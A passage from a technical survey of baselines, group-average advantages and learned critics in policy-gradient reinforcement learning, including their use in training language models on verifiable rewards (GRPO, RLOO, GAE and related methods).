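The gains in learning were therefore partly real, but they came from accepting bias in exchange for lower variance, which the papers had not intended. Even without a baseline, the usual policy-gradient estimator is not strictly unbiased, because most implementations drop the factor γᵗ from the REINFORCE formula. Adding a valid baseline leaves any existing bias unchanged.

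Tucker and colleagues concluded that a better value function would help more than making the baseline depend on the action. Their benchmark episodes stop after at most 1,000 steps, but most value functions ignored the time left. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the return is almost 100 early in an episode and only 9.6 with ten steps to go, even if the robot's posture is identical. Tucker and colleagues had the network predict an average reward rate, multiplied it by the discounted time remaining, and added a learned offset. This outperformed TRPO with either kind of extra baseline on all three robots tested, without introducing new bias.

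The study covered a few continuous-control benchmarks. Tucker and colleagues suggest that action-dependent baselines could still help where one action decides the outcome, such as stepping off a cliff.

### Later attempts to reduce variance

Zhong and colleagues also trained seven simulated robots with their baselines. Using a separate baseline for every parameter raised average returns by 27 to 29% over the ordinary value function, depending on which episodes they counted. This gain is surprisingly large given the small differences in variance on the walker. They did only four training runs per robot and tuned the baseline's settings for each robot. Their algorithm also fits the baseline to the same batch it then corrects, but they found that using independent samples made no significant difference to performance.

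Kaledin, Golubev and Belomestny (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Policy-Gradient Methods via Empirical Variance Minimization*, trained a state baseline to minimise the measured variance of the gradient instead of fitting it to the returns. This takes more computation, but it reduced the variance by factors of up to 1,000. Learning was at least as good as with the usual fit and sometimes considerably better. In some environments, however, the lower variance barely affected learning, a result Kaledin and colleagues connect to the findings of the Mirage study.

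### Equal variance, different policies

There is a theoretical reason to expect that a baseline matters only through variance. For a smooth objective, the expected improvement from one update with step size α is at least

(α − Lα²/2) ‖mean of the estimate‖² − (Lα²/2) × variance of the estimate,

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. A valid baseline leaves the mean alone, so it can affect this bound only through the variance.

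Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, tested this idea by comparing baselines with equal variance. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at b*, so b* + ε and b* − ε are equally noisy. They used the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the gradient according to how strongly each parameter affects the policy. For a softmax policy, playing action a adds

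α (r(a) − b) / π(a)

to that action's logit and leaves the others unchanged.

In the paper's main example, three actions give fixed rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy initially chooses them with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%. The baseline b* minimizes the variance of the gradient estimate, but some runs with it settled on the action with reward 0.7. With b* − 0.5, the policies settled quickly, some of them on that same action. With b* + 0.5, all 15 runs ended at the best action.

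The update rule explains the difference. If the baseline is lower than an action's reward, playing the action makes it more likely, even if a better one exists. The agent then plays it more often and can get stuck playing it, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. A higher baseline makes a mediocre action less likely after each play, so the agent keeps trying the others.

Chung and colleagues proved this for the same three rewards. If all three actions start out equally likely, b* is about 0.57. Each play of the 0.7 action raises its probability and moves b* down towards 0.5, so there is a positive chance that the agent plays this action forever. Any baseline between 0.7 and 1 gives a noisier gradient, but the policy then converges to the best action with probability 1 because every update favours that action.

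### An unbiased step and a good final policy

An unbiased gradient can lead to the wrong policy in an even simpler case. Two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, and the baseline is −1. The policy has a single parameter, and raising it raises p, the probability of the better action. Playing the better action adds 2α/p to the parameter, and playing the worse one subtracts α/(1 − p), so the parameter rises by 2α − α = α per step on average. But in simulations with three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs converged to the worse action.

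If p is 0.01, the average combines a 1% chance of a jump of 200α with a 99% chance of a loss of about α. As losses repeat within a run, the chance of the jump shrinks exponentially, and the jump may never happen. Unbiasedness describes the average over the actions the current policy could play next. A guarantee about the final policy has to cover the whole run, because each update changes the data the agent collects later.

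Chung and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a four-room grid with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, using exact Q values. Over 50 runs, low baselines made the policy settle early, often on poor behaviour. With b* − 1, the agent got stuck without reaching any goal. Higher baselines gave better returns, but the policies had not fully converged to the best route.

The proofs of failure concern the natural gradient, which takes very large steps when an action is rare. Chung and colleagues proved that the ordinary gradient, with suitably shrinking steps, converges to the better of two actions. In practice, they found that it could still get stuck for a long time with a negative baseline.

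### What the value function adds

In the three-action example, every run with V as the baseline reached the best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei, Chung and colleagues, 2023) proves that with the true V as the baseline, the natural policy gradient converges to an optimal policy with probability 1, and the expected shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. The result extends to tasks with finitely many states and actions if training can start in any state. Without a baseline, the same method has a positive probability of not converging to an optimal policy when all rewards are positive.

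Lower variance cannot explain this result, because the variance grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic, with or without the baseline. The baseline changes how strongly the agent reinforces an action that it already plays almost all the time. Suppose the policy plays the 0.7 action 99% of the time and the action with reward 0 almost all the rest of the time. V is then about 0.693, so playing the 0.7 action counts as a reward of only 0.007, a hundredth of what it would count without a baseline.

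Without a baseline, if the agent keeps drawing the same action, the combined probability of all the others shrinks exponentially. Its sum over all future steps is finite, so the agent has a positive chance of never trying another action. With V as the baseline, this probability shrinks no faster than 1/t, so the sum is infinite and the agent is certain to try another action eventually.

A policy can take a long time to escape a suboptimal action. Mei and colleagues simulated 20 actions with very noisy rewards, where the best action had a mean reward of about 0.97 and the second-best about 0.95. The policy started with an 88% probability of choosing the second-best action and took about 8 million updates to escape it.

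The proof also requires the true V, and Mei and colleagues leave learned baselines as an open question. The argument about committal behaviour suggests how learned baselines could fail. If a learned value stayed at 0.6 while the policy mostly played the 0.7 action, each further play would still count as a reward of at least 0.1. The agent could then become locked into that action, as it can with b*, even though the gradient would be unbiased at every step.

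Chung and colleagues guarantee convergence despite such errors, at least for a single repeated decision with one best action. The agent draws its actions from a separate behaviour policy that keeps trying every action, and corrects the updates with importance weights. If the smallest probability that this policy gives any action stays constant, at 1% for example, or falls more slowly than 1/√t, the natural policy gradient converges in probability to the best action with any bounded baseline. The weights increase the variance when the learned policy is close to uniform, but keep it bounded when that policy is nearly deterministic and the agent might otherwise get stuck on one action.

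## Group-average baselines in language-model training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the program gives each a reward, usually 1 if correct and 0 if not. Most methods treat a whole answer as a single action and the prompt as the state. The policy gradient is then the average of each answer's reward times its score, ∇log π(answer | prompt).

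The natural baseline is the prompt's value, which for a reward of 0 or 1 is p, the chance that the model answers correctly. Older methods estimate it with a second network, often as large as the language model itself. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without this network. It samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead gives each answer its own baseline, the average reward of the other G − 1 answers.

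### Including an answer's own reward

RLOO meets the condition for an unbiased gradient, because the model samples the other answers independently. GRPO does not, because the group mean includes the answer's own reward. The damage is very limited, however, since for every answer

reward − group mean = (1 − 1/G) × (reward − mean of the others).

Suppose one of four answers is correct. With GRPO's group mean of 0.25 as the baseline, the correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has −0.25. With RLOO, the baseline is 0 for the correct answer and 1/3 for each wrong one, so the advantages are 1 and −1/3. Each GRPO advantage is three quarters of the corresponding RLOO advantage.

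The expected gradient shrinks by the same factor of 1 − 1/G. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) notes that the learning rate absorbs this factor in practice. This works only if G is fixed. If some prompts had two answers and others eight, using the group mean would multiply their expected gradients by 1/2 and 7/8 respectively, giving more weight to the prompts with more answers.

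If all answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. With eight answers and a success rate of 5%, this happens about 66% of the time. The gradient is still unbiased, because the groups with a correct answer make up for it on average, but most of the computation is wasted. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) also point out in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so filler words get as much credit as the decisive step.

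### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original GRPO also divides each group's advantages by the standard deviation of its rewards. This looks like another harmless rescaling, but the divisor differs from prompt to prompt. With many answers it approaches √(p(1 − p)), so the expected gradient for a prompt becomes

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇ 2 arcsin(√p).

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, conclude that GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over prompts, where p is the model's success rate on a prompt, instead of the average of p. This gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Their formula for finite groups shows that the effect is much weaker when each group has few answers. The table gives the weight of a prompt relative to one with p = 0.5.

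| Success rate | No division | Division, 8 answers | Division, many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.41 | 5.03 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.41 | 5.03 |

With only two answers, the reweighting disappears. The standard deviation is 0.5 whenever the two rewards differ, so the division just doubles every advantage.

With large groups, an update can improve one objective and worsen the other. Suppose an update raises one prompt's success rate from 0.50 to 0.53 and lowers another's from 0.99 to 0.98. The average success rate rises by 0.01. But 2 arcsin(√p) rises by 0.060 for the first prompt and falls by 0.083 for the second, so GRPO's objective falls.

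Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such transformation to p itself. They add that the choice would not affect the final optimum if the model could learn to answer every prompt correctly, although it could still affect the course of training. Several later methods leave out the division, and *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that it biases the objective without improving performance.

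### The cost of estimating the baseline

A group mean is a noisy estimate of p, and this noise carries over into the gradient. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, measure the effect by rewriting the RLOO gradient as an average over all pairs of answers in a group. Each pair contributes

½ × (difference in scores) × (difference in rewards).

An average of this kind over all pairs is a U-statistic, and statisticians have long had formulas for its variance. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, use them to derive the exact mean squared error of the gradient for B prompts with G answers each:

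c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1)).

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradient differs between prompts, and c₂ is the noise that would remain within each prompt if the baseline were exactly p. The c₃ term is the noise added by estimating the baseline. It shrinks faster than the c₂ term as groups grow, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that GRPO with large groups performs as well as a method that uses the true value.

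They also call the group mean asymptotically optimal among baselines that depend only on the prompt. This claim assumes that, for a given prompt, an answer's reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of its score. Han and Hu doubt the assumption, because longer answers have larger scores and, in practice, tend to earn higher rewards. If they are right, the variance-minimising baseline that Greensmith and colleagues derived is higher than the mean reward.

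With a fixed total number of answers, larger groups mean fewer prompts, and the error is smallest at a group size of G = 1 + √(c₃/c₁). Gong and colleagues estimated the ratio c₃/c₁ at step 150 of training on five tasks. Their estimates imply a best group size of about 4 for converting numbers between bases, 18 for GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems) and 24 for DAPO-Math-17k, another mathematics dataset.

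The same estimates show how much a better baseline could help. The table gives each error as a multiple of the error with a perfect baseline and one answer per prompt, for the same total number of answers.

| Answers per prompt | GSM8K | Base conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.92 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 1.63 |
| 8 | 1.15 | 1.94 |
| 16 | 1.11 | 2.82 |
| 64 | 1.21 | 8.43 |

On GSM8K, even a perfect baseline would lower the error by only 10% compared with groups of 16. On base conversion, it would lower the error by 39% compared with groups of 4, and more than half of that reduction would come from spreading the answers over more prompts.

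Zhou and colleagues write that the best group size depends only on the data and the model's architecture. Gong and colleagues found that it also changes during training, and that the first estimate is usually too large for later steps. They therefore re-estimate it at intervals, using separate pilot answers so that the chosen size does not depend on the answers used to compute the gradient.

Removing the bias from the estimate of c₁ can make the choice of group size worse. The true c₁ is often so small that an unbiased estimate comes out at zero or below, and the formula then gives the largest group allowed. The biased estimate prevents this because it is too high on average. Gong and colleagues start from the unbiased estimate but penalise group sizes whose estimated error is uncertain, and they report better training than with fixed sizes.

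### Borrowing from other prompts

Zeng and colleagues reduce the noise by combining each prompt's mean with the mean of the whole batch, a form of shrinkage. For each answer, the baseline is

(1 − λ) × (mean reward of the prompt's other answers) + λ × (mean reward of the other prompts).

For n prompts, the best weight λ on the batch mean is (n − 1)/n × v/(v + s), where v is the average noise variance of the prompt means and s is the variance of the true success rates between prompts. This weight grows as the prompt means get noisier and as the true success rates get closer together.

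Zeng and colleagues trained with 64 prompts and four answers per prompt. Suppose the variance within a prompt averages 0.15 and s is 0.09. The leave-one-out mean uses three answers, so v is 0.05 and λ is about 0.35. Using this λ reduces the baseline's mean squared error from 0.05 to about 0.032, but it reduces the average squared advantage only from 0.20 to 0.182, because most of that comes from the randomness of the answer's own reward.

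The resulting baseline is a biased estimate of p, but the gradient is unbiased because the baseline does not depend on the answer's own reward. Both means exclude that reward, and the method estimates λ from the other prompts alone. A simpler version that used the full means would make the baseline depend on it. Zeng and colleagues found that their method outperformed RLOO on mathematics problems across models and benchmarks.

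*BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) needs only one new answer per prompt. Before training, it collects answers from the starting model to estimate that model's success rate on each prompt. A single parameter, β, converts these rates into predictions for the improving model. If the starting model solves a prompt 20% of the time, the prediction is 40% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 0.5. The method then scales each prediction up or down depending on how the actual rewards on the other prompts in the batch compare with their predictions.

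This last step gives the prompt's own reward zero weight. However, at each training step BASIS fits β to the whole batch, including that reward, so the baseline is not strictly independent of the answer. The bias is probably small in a large batch, since β is the only number fitted.

BASIS's value estimates had a mean squared error 69% lower than that of the batch mean, and also lower than that of a group mean from eight answers. Models trained with BASIS performed similarly to those trained with methods that use several answers per prompt, and needed substantially less online training time. That time does not include collecting answers before training.

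### A running value estimate

A method can also reuse rewards from earlier in training. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) keeps running counts of successes and failures for each prompt and uses the share of successes as the baseline. Before adding a new result, it shrinks the old counts according to how much the model has changed since the prompt was last used.

Suppose the counts are 3 successes and 5 failures, so the baseline is 0.375. If the next answer is correct, its advantage is 0.625. Shrinking the old counts by an eighth and adding the new success gives 3.625 and 4.375, so the next baseline is 0.453. Because the update comes after the advantage is computed, the baseline depends only on past answers and is independent of the current one.

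Xu and Ding then subtract the batch's average advantage and divide by the batch's standard deviation, both of which include the current answer. For a batch of B answers, the subtraction multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/B, just as subtracting the mean of a group of G answers multiplies it by 1 − 1/G. Unlike GRPO's division, theirs uses one number for the whole batch, so it does not give extra weight to easy or hard prompts.

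The method changes the objective by favouring prompts with an estimated success rate near one half, which it draws about 3.7 times as often as prompts at 1%. The gradient does not correct for this, so the method does not maximise the plain average success rate.

On five mathematics benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average with this method than with GRPO. The two methods differed in baseline, normalisation and choice of prompts. In simulations of tasks where answers take very different times to finish, training ran 4.35 times as fast because it could use each answer without waiting for the rest of its group.

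### Reading a value from the model's own states

A language model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes as it writes, carry information about how hard the problem is and whether the answer is correct. POISE, the method in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), predicts a prompt's value from these states and from the model's uncertainty about its tokens. It uses a linear regression, which takes very little compute compared with a separate value network.

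Predicting an answer's baseline from its own hidden states would remove part of the learning signal, because those states help predict whether that particular answer is correct. If the prediction were perfect, every advantage would be zero. POISE therefore samples two answers to each prompt and predicts each answer's baseline from the other's hidden states. It updates the regression only after computing the current baselines, so each baseline is independent of the answer it applies to.

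RLOO with two answers also takes the baseline from the other answer, but it uses that answer's reward, which is always 0 or 1, while a prediction can be close to the true success rate. In tests on four language models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, the regression was competitive with a separately trained value network and often more accurate. When Choi and colleagues trained two models on 92,000 prompts from six domains, POISE outperformed a variant of GRPO with eight answers per prompt.

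They also found that, with the baselines and the total number of answers held fixed, using more prompts with one answer each gave a less noisy gradient than using fewer prompts with eight answers each. The difference was larger when the prompts came from several domains, as expected from the c₁ term.

### Dividing by the number of successes

Independence from the current answer is not enough if the rest of the formula also depends on that answer. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to maximise the average of log p, which gives each prompt's gradient a weight of 1/p. The method, MaxRL, samples N answers and averages the scores of the K correct ones:

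(1/K) × (sum of the correct answers' scores).

If no answer is correct, the estimate is zero. Its expected value is exactly the gradient of

−[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + … + (1 − p)^N/N],

which is the series for log p cut off after N terms. With N = 1 this is ordinary training on the success rate, and a larger N brings the objective closer to log p. Extra answers therefore change what the method maximises as well as reducing noise.

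The usual proof for baselines needs a fixed divisor, but K depends on whether the current answer is correct. With two answers and p = 0.5, subtracting a constant 0.5 from both rewards would reduce the expected gradient by a sixth. MaxRL instead subtracts the average score of all N answers, which is a valid control variate because its mean over all possible groups of answers is zero. Subtracting it isn't guaranteed to lower the variance, but it generally did in tests.

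The implementation skips prompts with no correct answer, so it doesn't subtract the average score for them. The average score does not have mean zero over the remaining groups alone. Skipping the subtraction removes exactly the last term of the series, so N answers give the objective of order N − 1. With 16 answers, a prompt with a 1% success rate gets about seven times the weight of one at 50%, and a prompt at 99% gets about half the weight of the one at 50%.

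In a maze task, MaxRL with 4 answers per prompt outperformed RLOO with 128. MaxRL and GRPO were also each used to train two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Across four benchmarks, MaxRL did better than both GRPO and the untrained model in seven of eight cases when the models had many attempts at each problem. These gains come from MaxRL's different objective, so they do not show that its gradient estimate is less noisy.

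### Clipped importance ratios

The proof also fails when importance weights are capped. These weights correct for differences between the policy that generated an answer and the policy being trained. Training programs usually limit them to avoid extreme values, for example by capping large weights, discarding answers whose weights fall outside a range, or clipping every weight to an interval around 1.

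Han and Hu show how limiting the weights affects baselines. The weighted score averages zero when the weights are exact, so adding a constant to every reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Limiting the weights generally makes that average nonzero, and the constant then changes the expected gradient.

Suppose the generating policy chooses action B 10% of the time and the policy in training chooses it 50% of the time. The exact weights are 5 for B and 0.56 for A, and the scores for B's logit are 0.5 and −0.5. The weighted score averages 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. If the program caps weights at 2, the average becomes 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15. Training would then push the policy away from B even if both actions always earned a reward of 1.

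For whole answers, a group-average baseline solves this problem. It makes the gradient estimate a covariance between reward and weighted score, which does not change when a constant is added to the rewards. Some bias remains. If B earns 1 and A earns 0, the true gradient is 0.25, while the covariance with capped weights is only 0.115, so the update has the right direction but less than half the right size.

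Many programs limit the weight of each token separately. The average weighted score then depends on the text so far, and its sum over an answer varies between answers. This sum may be correlated with the reward, for example if correct answers tend to be longer. Subtracting a group mean cannot remove that correlation, so the gradient estimate contains an extra term.

Score centering removes it. At each position, the program calculates the average weighted score over every possible next token and subtracts this average from the weighted score of the token that the model wrote. This is feasible because the vocabulary is finite, whereas averaging over all possible answers is infeasible. Han and Hu recommend centering whenever a program caps token weights, even if the program already uses a group mean. Centering gives an unbiased estimate of the capped covariance at each token, but not of the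 true policy gradient.

Single-stream optimisation and POISE both clip the token weights in their updates. Their baselines are independent of the current answer, but this independence no longer guarantees an unbiased gradient once clipping takes effect.

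## Critics that replace part of the observed return

A baseline leaves the observed return in place and subtracts a number from it. Many actor-critic methods instead add up the rewards for a few steps, then replace all later rewards with the learned value of the state they have reached. This substitution is called bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical resampling method), and the learned value function is called the critic. Bootstrapping removes the noise from those later rewards, but the critic's errors then affect the gradient.

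### Temporal-difference errors and λ

The temporal-difference error, or TD error, compares two of the critic's predictions one step apart:

δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ).

The TD error estimates the action's advantage. If a token raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.40 to 0.55, an exact critic gives a TD error of 0.15 without discounting.

Adding up k TD errors, each discounted by its distance, gives the k-step advantage. The predictions in between cancel, which leaves

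rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(k−1) rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γ^k V̂(sₜ₊ₖ) − V̂(sₜ).

If the k steps reach the end of the episode, where the value is zero by definition, this is the full return minus a baseline.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, average the estimates for all k, giving the k-step estimate a weight of (1 − λ)λ^(k−1). The average simplifies to

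δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

This is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which equals the TD error at λ = 0 and the full return minus the baseline at λ = 1.

With an exact critic, the first TD error contains the action's whole effect on average. Later TD errors average zero whatever the action was, so they add only noise, which a λ below 1 reduces. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and a 50% chance of being correct, and each token contributes equally to the uncertainty. The return has variance 0.25, so each TD error has variance 0.00025. The table shows the estimate for the first token. The formulas in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) give the full return a weight of λ^(D−1) when D steps remain in the episode.

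| λ | Weight on the full return | Variance with an exact critic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00025 |
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 0.013 |
| 0.9975 | 0.08 | 0.050 |
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The discount γ also reduces variance. But Schulman and colleagues point out that if the goal is the undiscounted total, a γ below 1 biases the gradient even with an exact critic, because it drops effects much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. A λ below 1, by contrast, adds bias only if the critic is wrong.

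### Which errors reach the gradient

Write the critic's error in state s as e(s) = V̂(s) − V(s). Replacing V̂ by V + e in the k-step advantage splits it into two parts. The part with the true values averages exactly A(sₜ, aₜ), the true advantage. The rest is the bias:

γ^k E[e(sₜ₊ₖ) | sₜ, aₜ] − e(sₜ).

*Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for text generation. The term e(sₜ) depends only on the state before the action, so it works as a state baseline and cancels from the expected gradient. The error at sₜ₊ₖ remains because the action influences which state the agent reaches.

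At λ = 1, only the harmless term remains, so even a very inaccurate critic leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but at any lower λ it can bias learning. An error that was equal in all later states would still not bias the gradient, since it would add the same amount to the estimate for every action. But the error can't be equal everywhere if episodes end at different times, because the algorithm sets the value after the end to exactly zero, so there is no error there.

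Suppose there is no discounting and the critic overestimates the value of every unfinished state by 0.1. The agent has an answer that is correct with probability 0.60. It can submit the answer or keep editing, which lowers the probability to 0.55. It currently chooses each option half the time, so V is 0.575 and the critic predicts 0.675.

| Average estimate of the advantage | Submit | Keep editing |
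|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.025 | −0.025 |
| λ = 1 | −0.075 | −0.125 |
| λ = 0 | −0.075 | −0.025 |

At λ = 1 both estimates are too low by 0.1, and submitting is still better by 0.05. At λ = 0 the critic values the edited answer at 0.65 instead of 0.55, so editing looks better by 0.05. The expected gradient therefore has the wrong sign, though its size is correct, and collecting more data with this critic won't fix it.

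If the critic is too high by c, an action with D steps left in the episode, including its own, gets a bonus of c(1 − λ^(D−1)). With λ = 0.95, the bonus is zero for ending the episode at once, 0.40c for continuing for 10 more steps and 0.99c for 100 more. The agent learns to postpone the end even though nothing in the reward favours delay. A critic that is too low encourages the agent to finish early.

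### When a plugged-in critic gives the exact gradient

There is an exception, called compatible function approximation. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, prove that a learned function f(s, a) can replace Q in the policy gradient without any bias if it meets two conditions:

- The derivative of f with respect to its own parameters w equals the policy's score, ∇log π(a|s).
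- The fit has converged, so that the error Q − f, multiplied by the derivative of f, averages zero over the states and actions that the current policy visits. A least-squares fit satisfies this at its minimum.

Substituting the first condition into the second gives E[(Q − f)∇log π] = 0. This average is the difference between the true gradient and the gradient computed with f. The critic may still be wrong about Q, but only in ways that do not affect the policy gradient.

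For example, suppose a policy with a single parameter chooses among three equally likely actions, with rewards of 0, 6 and 3 and scores of −1, 0 and 1. The true gradient is the average of reward times score, (0 + 0 + 3)/3 = 1. A compatible critic must have the form w × score, and the least-squares fit gives w = 1.5. It predicts advantages of −1.5, 0 and 1.5, whereas the true advantages are −3, 3 and 0. The critic's highest prediction is for the third action, although the second is the best, but its gradient is (1.5 + 0 + 1.5)/3 = 1, which equals the true gradient.

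The data must come from the current policy. If the first action made up half the data and the other two a quarter each, the fit would give w = 1 and a gradient of 0.67.

For a softmax policy whose logits are linear in some features, a compatible critic is linear in the same features after subtracting their average under the policy. The critic's average under the policy is therefore zero in each state, so Sutton and colleagues describe it as an estimate of the advantage rather than Q. The theorem still holds if any function of the state is added to the critic. Sutton and colleagues also prove that the gradient converges to zero if the agent fully refits the critic before every update, takes suitably shrinking steps and receives bounded rewards.

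These conditions are demanding for a neural network because the critic needs one weight per policy parameter and its required form changes with every update. The theorem also doesn't guarantee less noise. If the agent fits w by least squares to the returns in a batch and then uses f on that batch, the fitting errors sum to zero when weighted by the scores, so the gradient estimate is the same as with the raw returns. To reduce the noise, the fit must use other data, usually from earlier policies, and then the second condition holds only approximately. Schulman and colleagues note that the theory gives no guidance on using the order of events in time, which GAE exploits.

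### Frequent rewards and a single final reward

Schulman and colleagues tested GAE on simulated robots and found the bias at λ = 0 prohibitively large. In results averaged over nine runs, a two-legged robot learned to walk best with λ between 0.96 and 0.99. For the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, the best λ was between 0.92 and 0.99. On a four-legged robot, λ = 0.96 did better than either λ = 0 or no value function. For standing up from the floor, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well.

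They also updated the policy before refitting the critic, because a critic that had memorised the batch would remove the learning signal.

With λ = 0.96 and γ = 0.995, TD errors more than about 22 steps ahead get little weight. Those 22 steps cover less than a quarter of a second, but the walking robot receives a reward for its forward speed at every step, so even this short window contains observed rewards. A language model usually receives its only reward at the end of its answer. With λ = 0.99 and an answer of 8,000 tokens, that reward has a weight of about 10⁻³⁵ in the first token's estimate, and the rest of the estimate comes from the critic.

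Length-adaptive GAE avoids this by setting λ = 1 − 1/(αL) for an answer of L tokens. The full return then has a weight of about e^(−1/α) at the first token, whatever the length. At α = 0.4, this weight is about 8%.

### A good fit to the wrong target

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, studied why training a language model with a critic can be unstable. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve at least some of the time. A sound method should reach nearly 100% on such a small set, so a failure would be due to the method rather than the difficulty of the problems. Each of the 1,500 iterations used 1,024 answers. The held-out test was average accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

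Qi and colleagues started with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method that limits each update by clipping the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. With λ = 1, training collapsed after initial progress, so an unbiased advantage was not enough by itself to keep training stable. Clipping based on the absolute change in probability made training stable, but lowering λ to 0.99 made it unstable again. They kept λ = 0.99 as a stress test because it exposes the policy to the critic's errors.

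The critic predicted success probabilities below 0 and above 1. Restricting its output to between 0 and 1 stabilised training and let the reward approach its maximum.

They then looked at how the critic learned. Many programs train it towards a bootstrapped target, the GAE estimate plus the critic's previous prediction. The usual measure of the critic's fit is explained variance, which is 1 minus the variance of the critic's errors divided by the variance of the target. Explained variance on the bootstrapped target quickly approached 1, which normally indicates an excellent fit, but the policy's training remained unstable.

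For example, suppose a critic predicts 0.2 throughout half of the answers and 0.8 throughout the rest, regardless of whether they are correct. Each answer has 1,000 tokens, and half of the answers are correct. With one-step targets, the target for every token except the last is the critic's own next prediction, which equals its current one. The explained variance is therefore about 0.996 against these targets but −0.36 against the final rewards, which is worse than predicting 0.5 every time.

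Qi and colleagues therefore gave the critic and the policy different values of λ, an idea they took from earlier work. The critic used λ = 1, so its target was the final reward, and the policy kept λ = 0.99. Rewards became more stable and rose faster. The policy's updates still used the critic's estimates in place of some of the observed return, but the critic itself was now trained directly on observed rewards. Schulman and colleagues had also trained their critic on full returns, but noticed no difference when they tried a bootstrapped target on their robots.

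In a later comparison on the small dataset, the policy fitted the training problems fastest with its λ fixed at 0.99, but held-out accuracy declined after an early peak. With λ = 1, held-out accuracy did not decline in this way, but learning was slower. Length-adaptive GAE with α = 0.4 gave the best compromise.

The full method also doesn't divide advantages by the batch's standard deviation, because doing so amplifies noise once the policy is nearly optimal and the true advantages are small. On 40,300 mathematics problems, with answers of up to 24,000 tokens, the method outperformed both an older critic-based recipe and a group baseline with 16 answers per prompt, with all three using the same total number of answers. On two models with 30 billion parameters, it beat the group baseline on one and matched it on the other. The older recipe made no progress after 100 steps on one of the two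 models.

This is good evidence that a critic can compete with a group mean, but it provides little evidence about the best λ, because the older recipe also used length-adaptive GAE and final rewards as targets. The older recipe differed only in its unbounded predictions and normalised advantages. The comparison matches the number of answers but doesn't count the computation and memory needed to train the critic.

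### Better critics without bootstrapping

*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) uses λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic in all its main experiments, so the critic serves only as a baseline. Unlike a group mean, this baseline can change as the answer progresses, so different tokens get different advantages.

It can also use information that the policy never sees, such as the correct answer. As with any baseline, this information must be independent of the current token, given the text so far. A reference solution meets this condition, as do the model's other answers to the same prompt and their rewards, which RLOO already uses. A later error message does not, since the token may have influenced it.

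Venkatraman and colleagues tested such privileged critics with a 4-billion-parameter model, averaging results over two or three training runs per setting. In CodeIO, the model must predict a program's output or find a suitable input. In Sudoku, it fills in one cell per turn.

| Task | Answers per prompt | Extra information | Ordinary critic against group mean | Privileged critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
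| Reasoning puzzles | 1 | Correct answer | Not applicable | Better than the ordinary critic |
| Reasoning puzzles | 8 | Correct answer | Better | Best |
| CodeIO | 4 | Other three answers and rewards | Slightly worse | Best |
| Sudoku | 4 | Solved grid | Worse | Best |

The gain from extra information was largest in Sudoku. An ordinary critic has to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a half-filled grid can still be completed, while a critic given the solved grid only has to compare the two. On Qi and colleagues' small dataset, however, a critic that saw the reference answers sped up training, but held-out accuracy peaked earlier and then fell. An unbiased gradient of the training reward doesn't protect against overfitting to the training problems. On their larger dataset, showing the critic the answers improved both training speed and held-out accuracy.

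When extra information is unavailable, Venkatraman and colleagues suggest mixing the critic's prediction with the average reward of the prompt's other answers. Their method, TETHER, starts with this group average alone and gives the critic more weight as its predictions improve. It sets the weight using earlier batches, so the mixture is still a valid baseline. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks and the group average on two, but did worse than the group average on Sudoku.

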